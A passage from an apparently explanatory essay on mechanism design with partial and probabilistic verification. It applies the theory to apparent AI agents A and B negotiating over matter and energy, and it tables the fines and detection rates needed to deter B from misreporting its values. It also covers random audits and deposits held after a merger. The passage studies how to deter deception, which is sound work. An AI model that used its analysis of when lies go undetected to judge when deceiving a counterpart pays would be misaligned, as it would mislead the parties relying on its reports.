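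The revelation principle can fail under partial verification. It normally guarantees that whatever a rule can achieve, a rule under which agents report truthfully can achieve too. According to *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020), Green and Laffont found the condition under which the principle still holds. If one type can pass for a second, and the second for a third, then the first must also be able to pass for the third.

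The crude check on B violates this condition. An agent with a true value of 0.2 can claim 0.4, and one at 0.4 can claim 0.6, but an agent at 0.2 can't claim 0.6. A could therefore offer extra matter to any agent that claims 0.6. An agent at 0.4 would have to lie to get it, but by lying it would prove that its value isn't 0.2. So the best rule may tolerate some lies. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) proves that finding good rules is computationally hard when the revelation principle may fail.

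Later research also covers checks that catch a lie only some of the time. In *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (2018), an agent that the check catches has to pay a fine. Suppose A's check catches B's lie with probability q and never accuses an honest agent. B gets H if it is honest and L if it lies, and if caught, it keeps the deal but pays a fine worth F to it. Lying is unprofitable if

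q × F > L − H

B gets 0.8 if it is honest. It gets about 0.87 from its best lie about how much it values each resource, and 0.998 from the extreme lie that leaves A only 1% of the matter. The table shows how large the fine must be.

| Chance of catching the lie | Fine needed against the best lie about the two resources | Fine needed against the extreme lie |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 0.29 | 0.79 |
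| 10% | 0.73 | 1.98 |

The fine can't take 1.98 from B, because everything B could get from the deal is worth less than 1. Even if the fine takes all of B's gains, the check has to detect the extreme lie at least 20% of the time, compared with about 8% for the milder one. A can therefore use a weaker check if it also restricts what B may report.

False accusations raise the required fine. If the check also flags an honest B with probability f, the condition becomes (q − f) × F > L − H. With q at 25% and f at 5%, the fine needed to deter the milder lie rises from 0.29 to 0.37, and an honest B expects to lose about 0.02. If f were 20%, the fine would have to be about 1.5, more than B could pay.

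If a reliable check uses a lot of resources, A can apply it at random. In the model of *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022), which builds on work by Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman, the chance of a check depends on what the agent reports. An agent caught lying gets nothing, and an agent is certain to get the good if the check confirms its report. If A's check always worked and the fine were 0.5, A would need to check only about 15% of the time to deter the milder lie. But A would have to commit to this in advance, because once B has decided to be honest, checking only wastes resources.

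A also has to choose a fine that will hurt B without knowing B's goals. If B has exaggerated its interest in matter, losing matter will hurt it less than A expects. A fine of 0.3 units of each resource avoids this problem. An agent's values for all the matter and all the energy add up to 1, so the fine lowers B's utility by exactly 0.3 whatever its goals. B would have to deposit those resources under joint control before it reports. In a merger, the successor could hold the deposit and keep examining B's records as its abilities improve, so B could lose the deposit for a lie that A missed, even after B had shut down.
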